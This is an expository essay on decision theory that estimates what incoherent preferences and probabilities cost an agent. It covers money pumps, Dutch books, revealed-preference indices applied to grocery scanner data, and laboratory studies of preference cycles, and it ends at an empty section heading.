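# How Much Incoherent Preferences and Beliefs Cost an Agent in Realistic Environments

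## What is incoherence, and how is it supposed to cost an agent anything?

In decision theory, an agent's preferences, choices or probabilities are incoherent when no single utility function and probability distribution could produce them. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, and a utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. Philosophers and economists have long held that incoherence is a defect because it exposes the agent to loss. Someone could offer the agent a series of trades or bets that it would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned this possibility in passing in a 1926 essay, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used the same reasoning to predict how very capable machines will behave.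 The classic arguments don't establish how much an agent loses through incoherence in ordinary circumstances.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

To prefer A to B is to find A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson set out the four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on preferences in 1944.

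*Completeness* means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone has incomplete preferences if, for example, they cannot say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, but are not indifferent either. For economists who equate preference with choice, completeness follows automatically, since the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers treat a preference as the judgement behind the choice, and many of them doubt that rationality requires a judgement on every pair of options.

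*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A preference cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) violates it.

*Continuity* rules out outcomes so bad that an agent would not accept even the slightest risk of them for a gain. Many people say they would never risk death for $10, but they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a slight risk of death.

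*Independence* means that when two gambles share some part, the shared part makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers. People often violate this one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, gives a simplified version of the best-known case, the Allais paradox, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, written in 2017. Most people would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most would also take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second pair of gambles is only the first pair with a coin flip in front, where heads pays nothing. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero. The first choice then implies

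u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

and halving both sides gives

0.5 × u($1 million) > 0.45 × u($5 million),

which is the opposite of the second choice. No utility function allows both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy the four conditions exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The theorem takes these probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage extended it to agents who have to rely on their own estimates. He showed that suitably consistent preferences reveal a probability distribution as well as a utility function.

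An agent counts as an expected-utility maximizer if its choices fit the right pattern, even if it calculates nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who accepts every option that saves a life for less than $500,000 and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000 per life. If no option falls between those prices, valuing a life at $510,000 fits these choices as well as valuing it at $590,000. The administrator may find pricing a life repugnant and never think of a number.

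### Two worked losses

The standard illustration of how incoherence costs an agent is the money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money. Suppose an agent has $100 and owns item A. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A and $97, while the trader has gained $3. The agent would still have A and $100 if it had turned down all three offers. Its sequence of choices is therefore dominated, meaning that another available sequence was at least as good in every respect and better in some.

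In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a corrupt dean who offers a job candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate cares about both prestige and pay and ranks the contracts in a circle. The dean charges $20 a swap, and after three swaps the candidate holds the original offer and is $60 poorer. The pump works because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another will give up some amount, perhaps tiny, to get it. This version also requires the agent to judge each offer as though no more were coming, but Gustafsson constructs longer schemes meant to exploit agents who look ahead.

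An agent whose preferences violate independence can also be money-pumped. In Yudkowsky's example, a player starts with a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to switch to a 45% chance of $5 million. A coin then comes up tails, which raises the player's chance of $5 million to 90% and makes the $1 million certain for anyone who switches back. The player now prefers the certain $1 million and pays a second penny to switch.

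For probabilities, the corresponding device is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It then values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at 60 cents too. It buys both from a bookmaker for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent collects $1 and loses 20 cents. If the two probabilities had added up to 0.8, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the agent instead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* supplement, the two probabilities are 0.51 each, and the certain loss on the same $1 tickets is only 2 cents. The loss grows with the size of the tickets, so any measure of incoherence in money has to fix the stakes.

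Some inconsistencies are harder to see. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent puts the chance of rain at 0.6, the chance of a late train if it rains at 0.7, and the chance of both at 0.2, when the last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A bookmaker sells the agent ten tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, for $6 in total, and ten that each pay $1 if the train is late given rain, for $7, refunded if it stays dry. The bookmaker also buys from the agent, for $2, ten tickets that each pay $1 if it rains and the train is late. The bookmaker gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the train is late. To find this guaranteed profit, someone has to compare three prices and know the rule that connects them.

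These examples generalize. For any set of betting odds that violates the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees one side a loss. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no set of bets guarantees a loss if the odds obey the axioms, given limits on which bets count. Susan Vineberg reviews the mathematics in *Dutch Book Arguments*, her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

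### Three kinds of loss

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this reasoning into discussions of AI. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he counts a system as exploited when it gives up resources and gets nothing that it values in return. The standard has to be the system's own values, because an outsider may see a loss where the system got what it wanted. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), points out that any record of behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories of the world. A traveller who pays to go from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back to San Francisco may have wanted the tour, so we can't call the fares a loss without knowing something about the traveller's goals.

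Omohundro's definition does not require anyone to gain, and it covers losses that arise in quite different ways.

The textbook case is extraction. An exploiter, a party that offers trades or contracts to profit from another's incoherence, works out the agent's preference cycle and sells it the swaps in the right order. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, uses "exploited" and "money-pumped" only for losses that are someone else's gain.

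An agent can lose by accident, without anyone planning to exploit it. If the traveller did not want a tour, and only preferred each city to the last, the circle costs $150 at $50 a ride. The taxi drivers earn ordinary fares and need not know the traveller's preferences. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with fruit. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends with five apples and one orange. Nobody had to cheat her for her to lose three apples, because she treated an orange as worth four apples in the first trade and as worth two or three in the others.

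Incoherence can waste an agent's effort even without a trading partner. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts describes two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. She also describes a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything, so that it tries to expand into textiles one week and to cut everything outside its core business the next. Inconsistent valuations waste resources in the same way. Yudkowsky's hospital can spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three lives or $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one. An administrator who wants only to save lives but funds the transplant and refuses the machine lets patients die without advancing any other goal.

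### The size of the loss

For losses that come from going round in circles, a simple identity separates the things one would have to know:

**expected loss = cycles offered × chance the agent goes all the way round × loss per round**

"Cycles offered" is how many times in a given period the agent meets the full sequence of opportunities that would bring it back to where it began. "Loss per round" is the average loss over the rounds it completes. If the agent with $100 meets ten full cycles in a year, completes one in five and loses $3 each time, its incoherence costs it $6 a year. If a trader instead offered it a cycle every day and it never refused, the same preferences would leave it with $1 after 33 days.

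The identity includes the middle term because an unfinished cycle isn't necessarily a loss. An agent that pays $1 to exchange A for C and then receives no more offers has bought something it preferred to A at a price it was willing to pay. Similarly, a Dutch book guarantees a loss only if the agent takes every bet in the set, since each bet alone is a fair gamble. The identity also applies when later work undoes earlier work, with time and materials in place of dollars. It does not apply to the hospital, which never completes a cycle, so we have to count the lives directly.

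The classic arguments establish that the product can be greater than zero in some possible situation, but they were never meant to estimate its terms. Gustafsson assumes that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on the luck of which situations it meets, and concludes that it does not matter how unlikely the agent is ever to meet a money pump. He adds that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. He also chooses the loss per round himself, in a thought experiment where a sequence of offers leads the agent to pay over $1 million for something it could have kept for free, provided that a penny more or less does not disturb its preferences.

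Vineberg has similar reservations about Dutch books. The "sure loss" happens only if the bets go ahead. An incoherent agent might never meet a clever bookmaker, might avoid one, or might decline to bet. An opponent who swapped sides with the agent on every bet would give it a sure gain. Incoherence is much more closely tied to real loss when the agent must post odds and a profit-seeking opponent chooses the bets, but even then the opponent may miss the chance if finding it takes very complicated logic. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, makes the general point that an agent open to exploitation in theory may face little of it in practice.

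### Would a capable agent become coherent?

Yudkowsky thinks the losses matter enough to shape advanced agents. His argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, starts from the correspondence between incoherence and dominated behaviour, though Thornley disputes that the coherence theorems establish it. Yudkowsky argues that a highly capable agent may be produced by learning from reward, selection, or its own self-revision, and that any such process will tend to remove behaviour when a better alternative takes little computation to find. This can happen without anyone identifying the behaviour as incoherent, because spending $150 to end up where you started is visibly a waste of $150. The agent can also find and fix any incoherence simple enough for people to predict, so a sufficiently optimized agent should look coherent to human observers.

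This claim is weaker than saying that such an agent will be coherent. Yudkowsky accepts that full consistency takes too much computation for any real agent. He also allows for exceptions. Some predictable incoherence might not harm the agent, in which case spending even a little computing power to remove it would be a waste. An agent could also be powerful without having gone through enough optimization, for instance if its makers ran fixed algorithms on enormous hardware and kept it from modifying itself. Harmless incoherence could be a small part of an agent's incoherence or most of it, depending on how often its cycles come up and how much the agent loses when they do.

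Grace agrees about the direction of the pressure but is much less sure of its strength. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the primary author, she lists roughly what must be true before the possibility of loss leads an agent to change itself. An example from her companion essay helps illustrate these conditions. An assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then switches to an evenings-only deal to save $1. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered.

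- **The agent can detect the incoherence.** This may be hard, since the fault lies in a relation among many preferences that the agent may have no clear access to. Each of the program's three purchases looks sensible.
- **The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.** A dollar a week might not be, if other faults cost more.
- **The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.** Grace notes that an agent could reason the other way: the lost money is equivalent to a set of exchanges, each of them good, so losing it must be good. To reform, it has to give its preference for money over nothing more weight than the preferences that led it round the circle.
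- **The agent is in a position to alter its own preferences.** A program that sees the waste but cannot change what produces it will go on wasting.

Outside pressure can also push a program toward coherence. Makers who dislike the consequences of its mistakes can rewrite it, and more coherent rivals may outcompete it. Grace doubts that coherence gives the makers a separate motive for rewriting, since they want the program to serve their own preferences. She concludes that an incentive toward coherence exists but may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Her main evidence is that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not stopped people from contradicting themselves on the Allais paradox. She does not put much weight on the comparison with people, because engineers have built machines that quickly did things evolution took that long to achieve, and because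 how hard it is for an agent to reform itself depends on the machinery it has for doing so.

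## How can the size of an incoherence be measured in money?

The losses in the classic examples could be any size because the prices and stakes are invented. To measure how incoherent a real agent is, we need a loss calculated from the agent's own behaviour and a sensible amount to divide it by. Economists have found both in records of what people buy, and statisticians and philosophers have found both for probabilities.

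### What purchases reveal

Economists often infer preferences from purchases, a method they call revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost the same or less, the shopper reveals that the first is at least as good to them as the second. If the other basket would have cost less, the shopper reveals a strict preference for the first, because someone who found the two equally good could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on something else.

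Number the shopping trips, and write p₁ · x₂ for what the second trip's basket would have cost at the first trip's prices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, then forbids cycles. If

p₁ · x₁ ≥ p₁ · x₂, p₂ · x₂ ≥ p₂ · x₃, and so on as far as basket n,

then basket n must not be strictly preferred to basket 1, so pₙ · xₙ must not exceed pₙ · x₁. The economist S. N. Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it.

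Suppose a shop sells two goods. On the first trip they cost $2 and $1, and the shopper buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second. On the next trip they cost $1 and $2, and the shopper buys 3 of the first and 3.5 of the second.

| | Cost at first prices | Cost at second prices |
|---|---|---|
| First basket (4, 2) | $10 | $8 |
| Second basket (3, 3.5) | $9.50 | $10 |

On each trip, the shopper spent $10 on one basket when the other was cheaper. The first trip reveals a strict preference for the first basket over the second, and the second trip reveals the reverse, which violates GARP. The shopper also bought more of the first good when its price was higher.

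GARP is a pass-or-fail test. A shopper fails it whether their choices miss consistency by a cent or by half the grocery bill.

### Two ways to score a violation

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, score a violation by what an exploiter could make from it. Someone who knew both of the shopper's choices could do the opposite, buying the second basket at the first prices for $9.50 and the first basket at the second prices for $8. The exploiter could then sell the shopper each basket for the $10 that the shopper was willing to pay. The profit is $0.50 + $2 = $2.50, and the shopper's total spending is $20, so the money pump index is 12.5%. For a cycle of n baskets the formula is

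**MPI = [p₁ · (x₁ − x₂) + p₂ · (x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ · (xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁ · x₁ + p₂ · x₂ + … + pₙ · xₙ]**

Each term on top is the difference in price between the basket the shopper bought and the next one in the cycle.

Afriat had proposed a different score. Choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count a basket as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent:

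**e × (pₖ · xₖ) ≥ pₖ · xₗ**

When e is 1, this is the ordinary comparison. Lowering e discards the comparisons where the other basket was only slightly cheaper, and at 0 no violations can remain. The Afriat index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In the example, the first comparison disappears once e falls below 0.95, because the second basket would have cost $9.50 out of $10. The other comparison remains, but one comparison can't make a cycle, so the Afriat index is 0.95. Economists interpret this as tolerating waste of about 5% of spending.

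The two scores differ because the money pump index adds up every link in the cycle, while the Afriat index depends on the link that is easiest to break. Suppose the second trip's prices had been 12.5 cents and $2.75. The second basket would still have cost $10, but the first would have cost only $6. The money pump index would rise to ($0.50 + $4)/$20 = 22.5%, and the Afriat index would stay at 0.95.

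With three baskets the two scores can reach opposite verdicts. Echenique and colleagues construct a case from a small positive number δ:

| Trip | Prices | Basket | Cost of basket | Cost of next basket in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/δ, δ) | (δ², 0) | δ | δ |
| 2 | (δ, 1/δ) | (δ²/(1+δ²), δ²/(1+δ²)) | δ | δ |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | δ² |

The first two links are exact ties, so only the third contributes to the exploiter's profit. The money pump index is (1 − δ²)/(1 + 2δ), which is 82.5% when δ is 0.1 and approaches 100% as δ shrinks, so an exploiter with exact knowledge could take most of this shopper's money. But the Afriat index is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. Setting e even slightly below 1, which amounts to giving the shopper slightly less to spend on each trip, breaks both ties, and the remaining comparisons form no cycle.

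### What supermarket records show

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. Checkout scanners recorded about 103,000 purchases in fourteen categories, such as cereal, coffee, eggs and ice cream. To reduce the effect of stockpiling, they added up each household's purchases over four-week periods, which gave 26 baskets per household and 325 pairs of baskets to compare. They also looked for cycles of three and four baskets, but not longer ones, because the number of possible cycles grows too fast.

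They found violations in 396 of the 494 households. All but one of these violated GARP in at least one simple pair, like the shopper with two baskets above. The violations were mostly small. The average money pump index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 at the average monthly spending of $213, and only a handful of households had a typical violation above 10%. For the pairs, the average Afriat index was about 0.97. The two scores agreed fairly well on pairs, with a correlation of 0.78 between the money pump index and 1 minus the Afriat index. When the researchers included the longer cycles, the correlation fell to 0.52, as one would expect if the indices treat extra links differently.

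Some or all of these violations may come from errors in the data. The analysis used shelf prices, but 14% of purchases took place at a different price, mainly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues therefore asked how large a money pump would appear if every household were perfectly consistent and the recorded prices were slightly wrong. They based the typical error on the coupon discounts, which had a standard deviation of 1.1 cents per unit. With errors that large, none of the observed money pumps was big enough to reject consistency at the 5% level. They had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size before the test rejected consistency for about 5% of the violations.

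This is weak evidence that the households were consistent, because the test has low power and can easily miss real inconsistency. The researchers could not calculate exactly how large a money pump would result from errors in the prices, so they used an upper bound, which makes the test reject consistency too rarely. They also had to assume that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household on every trip. The safest reading is that small price errors could explain the violations, so the data don't settle whether the households were incoherent at all.

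As a standard check on such data, the researchers simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among the goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, so real households looked far less consistent than random ones. This is probably because a shopper who spends a random share of the budget on each of many goods still buys less of whatever is expensive, as a sensible shopper does. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor benchmark for irrationality.

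They also tested whether changing tastes could be the cause, since a household that wants different things in different months can look incoherent when it isn't. If tastes for ice cream differ between summer and winter, comparisons between those seasons should give larger money pumps. But the average index was 1.5% between summer and winter, lower than the 2.2% between winter and spring. The researchers note that stores tend to cut prices when demand peaks, which could hide a seasonal change in taste.

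According to the paper's summary, poorer, older, less educated and smaller households had more severe violations. But once the researchers accounted for all four characteristics together, only income and family size still had a statistically significant association with the index. Violations were less severe in households earning over $20,000 a year than in poorer ones, and in households with more than four members than in those with one or two. Other economists have since used the Afriat index to ask whether consistent choosers are also wealthier.

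### From the index to an actual loss

The 6% figure overstates what a typical household in the study could have lost to an exploiter. Echenique and colleagues call the exploiter in their calculation "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real exploiters drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. In the identity from the previous section, the index estimates only the loss per round, not how often anyone offers the cycle or how often the shopper completes it.

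A real exploiter would have to predict the households' choices, whereas the calculation uses choices they had already made. In the example with two baskets, the exploiter sells the first basket to the shopper on the first trip, but can only buy it cheaply at the prices of the second. The exploiter would have to hold a stock beforehand or wait for the earlier prices to return, and then hope that the shopper made the same choice again. Storing the food and persuading the household to buy it from a stranger would also cost money.

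The 6% figure also applies only to the purchases that form a violation. The typical household with violations had two among its 325 pairs of baskets, and two pairs cover at most four of the 26 periods. Even an exploiter who predicted everything and had no costs would collect only 6% of spending in those four periods. For a household that spent roughly $5,500 on this food over two years, that is about $51, or a little under 1% of the total.

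Averaging the index over a household's violations can also make the household look less consistent when it has become more consistent. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give an example with three purchases and four cycles, worth $2, $1, $2 and $1 to an exploiter, for an average of $1.50. A slight change to one basket removes both $1 cycles, which makes the shopper more consistent but raises the average to $2. They propose using the most an exploiter could extract, which is $2 both before and after the change.

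Lanier and colleagues also show that the money pump can be interpreted without an exploiter. In the example with two baskets, the shopper could have bought the second basket on the first trip and the first basket on the second, paying $17.50 instead of $20 for the same goods. The $2.50 saving equals the exploiter's profit. But the saving is real only if the shopper would have been just as happy with the baskets in the other order. Someone who buys one unit each of two festive goods at $1 per unit, and two of each during the holidays at $2 per unit, could also have saved money by swapping the baskets, but would have had fewer festive goods during the holidays, when they wanted more.

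An exploiter could also make $2 from that festive shopper, by losing $2 in the first round and gaining $4 in the second. The shopper's purchases still satisfy GARP. Lanier and colleagues explain that GARP rules out only the pumps in which the exploiter never loses money in a round. A person can therefore be open to a money pump, in the broader sense, while maximizing a reasonable utility function on each trip.

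Money can also be a poor guide to how bad a choice was for the person who made it. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester consider someone who almost always follows one ranking of the options but makes a single mistake. Choosing the worst option is a more serious mistake than choosing the second-best, but the Afriat index can score it as milder because the index depends on the options' prices. Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to count how many better options the person passed over.

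### Dutch books by degree

With probabilities, the choice of what to divide by matters even more. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of language models, uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test, because multiplying all the stakes by the same number can make the loss arbitrarily large. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) avoids this problem by treating each bet as an investment and dividing the sure loss by the money that one of the parties puts up.

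The agent that assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain pays $1.20 for two $1 tickets and gets back $1. It loses 20 cents of the $1.20, so its *rate of loss* is about 17%. The opponent stakes the remaining 80 cents of the tickets' combined $2 face value and gains 20 cents, so the opponent's *rate of profit* is 25%.

The opponent may get the highest rate of sure profit by betting against only some of the agent's probabilities. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), the same three researchers consider an agent that gives probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 to three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If the opponent sells the agent a $1 ticket on each of the first two, the opponent collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1. The opponent puts up 70 cents for a sure profit of 30 cents, a rate of 3/7. Selling the third ticket as well would raise the sure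 profit to 50 cents, but the opponent would have to put up $1.50, and the rate would drop to 1/3.

The economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divide instead by the total face value of the tickets, whichever side buys them. Let pᵢ be the agent's probability for event i, bᵢ the opponent's stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ equal to 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked is

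**max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]**

The opponent chooses the bets that maximize its worst-case gain. Against the agent with two probabilities of 0.6, that gain is 20 cents on $2 of tickets, a ratio of 0.10.

This number is also the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single probability. The agent can become coherent by lowering both of its probabilities from 0.6 to 0.5, a change of 0.10 each. If some coherent forecast lies within 0.10 of every stated probability, then under that forecast no bet at the agent's odds has an expected profit above 10 cents per dollar staked. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one, so 10 cents is the limit. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, shows that some set of bets reaches it. De Bona and Finger (2015),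 in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, had established this kind of match between distances and Dutch books for a wider family of measures, several of which can be calculated by linear programming.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model forecasting a stock's return put probability 0.4000 on a small fall, 0.3833 on a small rise, and 0.8167 on a return in either range. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. At prices set by the model's probabilities, an opponent can buy bets that pay a third of a dollar on each of the first two events, sell one that pays the same on the combined event, and make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent.

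This score can only stay the same or rise as the researcher asks about more events, so two agents' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions. The score also doesn't measure accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Such a forecaster would score zero but lose heavily in any real market.

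Profit per dollar staked also doesn't measure the share of its wealth an agent would lose, which depends on how much it bets. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a limit for an agent whose current forecast differs from the forecast it expects to hold after learning more. Let D be the largest difference between the two forecasts' probabilities for any event. If the agent can't lose more than it has, the largest share of its wealth that an opponent can take as a sure loss is D/(1 + D). A difference of 0.10 would put about 9% of the agent's wealth at risk if it accepted every contract it regarded as fair.

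## How often would ordinary events lead an agent round a cycle of preferences?

The money pump index measures how much money an agent loses in going round a cycle once. How often an agent does this without anyone planning it depends on whether agents really have cyclic preferences, and on whether the right swaps come up in the right order in ordinary life.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Several early experiments looked for cycles in people's preferences and found no significant ones. Tversky (1969) set out to produce them in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He began with an employer who might hire the more intelligent of two candidates unless their intelligence scores are within three points, in which case the employer treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced. If candidates are lined up so that intelligence rises in small steps while experience falls, this rule picks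 the more experienced of any two neighbours but the more intelligent of the two at the ends, which makes a cycle.

Tversky built five gambles in the same way:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| b | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| c | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| d | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| e | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to see. He expected some people to take the larger prize when comparing neighbours and the better odds when comparing a with e.

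Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a screening test. The eight whose choices leaned towards a cycle came back for five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair of five gambles 20 times. People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Six of the eight had cycles, all in the direction he had predicted. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. This student preferred each gamble to exactly two of the other four, and so had no favourite.

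The cycles depended on careful spacing of the probabilities and prizes. Tversky gave 36 other, unscreened students a shorter test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern he was looking for with the original set, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he shrank the steps in the prizes.

He also asked students to choose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. For the 15 students who passed a screening test, 31% of the sets of three applicants formed a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes chose inconsistently. None of the students realized that their preferences were intransitive, and a few flatly denied it and asked to see the record.

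### Cyclic preferences or changing ones?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that counting which option someone chooses more often in each pair can produce a cycle even when their preferences are never cyclic. They imagine a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 of 30 choices. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer meeting place, so her ranking changes from day to day but is always transitive.

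A person who chooses like the adviser, with a ranking that changes but is always transitive, has to satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality. If P(A, B) is how often they choose A over B, then for any three options

**P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1**

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, would score 1.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce those choices.

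When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, only one broke its limits by a statistically significant margin. The student with no favourite broke them by amounts that chance could easily explain. The researchers also tested 107 sets of data from groups of people and found four significant violations, about what chance alone would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students and no screening, and added two new sets of gambles. One student broke the limits significantly, in two of the three sets. The test was reasonably sensitive. When the researchers simulated people whose choices broke the limits in a thousand different ways, it detected 77% of them.

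But *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) points out that passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. Consider someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and has the reverse cycle the other half. They choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, which easily satisfies the inequality, although their preferences are never transitive. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) prove more generally that, under a condition they call monotonicity, nontransitive preferences produce the same behaviour as a model of transitive but random choice.

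The distinction also matters less for losses than for psychology. Suppose an agent's ranking changes at random before each offer. Half the time it will prefer the new option to the one it holds, so it will keep paying for swaps as long as the offers come. Each payment buys something of value if the agent's needs have really changed, as the adviser's do, but the money is wasted if the changes are just mistakes, even though each mistaken ranking was transitive.

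### Tests that allow for noise

Two later groups of researchers tried to find cycles that noise could not explain. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, gave 100 students at the University of Warwick ten specially designed sets of three gambles, plus one of a more familiar kind for comparison. The students made every choice twice, with other tasks in between, and played one of their choices for real money. In the most productive set, each amount had a one-in-three chance:

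- X paid £15, £15 or £3
- Y paid £10 whatever happened
- Z paid £27, £5 or £5

The most common pattern was to prefer the certain £10 to X, X to the long shot Z, and Z to the certain £10. Cycles in either direction made up 59% of the responses to this set, compared with an average of 26.5% across the ten designed sets and 6% in the comparison set. Every student gave at least one cyclical set of answers. When students gave the same answers on both occasions, which makes a slip less likely, 32% of the repeated patterns were cycles.

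Changes in preference alone can't produce a figure like 59%. Someone who redraws a transitive ranking before every choice and then chooses without error will complete a cycle at most a third of the time. Errors can raise this rate. Someone who firmly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but guesses between X and Z, will seem to cycle half the time.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, therefore estimated a separate error rate for each choice from how often people answered differently the second time. He found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the eleven sets, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students truly had the more common cycle. The average estimate across all the sets was 18%, and the estimate for the comparison set was zero. His model fitted the set with the most cycles poorly, so the 51% estimate is less reliable than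 the other two. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, interpreted the reanalysis as generally supporting the original finding.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used decision times to distinguish real preferences from mistaken choices. People decide more slowly and make more errors when they are close to indifferent, so mistaken choices tend to be slow. The researchers counted a preference for X over Y as established only if, for every possible time limit, the person had chosen X within the limit at least as often as Y. A cycle in which every preference passes this test can't come from transitive preferences plus noise, provided that the noise doesn't favour either option on average and that stronger preferences produce faster choices.

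They applied the method to two existing experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. Many preferences were too unclear to establish, but among the possible cycles where every preference was clear, an average of 19% were real cycles in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The rate varied a great deal from person to person, and some people in the second experiment had no cycles. One participant usually chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450, but then chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400. Like this participant, people typically accepted a series of small trade-offs and then undid them all in one large one, much as Tversky's students had.

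The dispute continues. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured each person's preferences and then built choices that should have made that person cycle, but they saw only a few cycles. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, however, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a version of Tversky's theory to six replications of his gambles and found that many individuals violated his majority standard in predictable ways.

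I think these results show that real cycles exist but that most choices don't produce them. The 14% to 19% rates come from gambles that researchers picked because they might cause cycles, so those rates are closer to an upper limit than to an average for everyday life.

### Sensible choices that look cyclic

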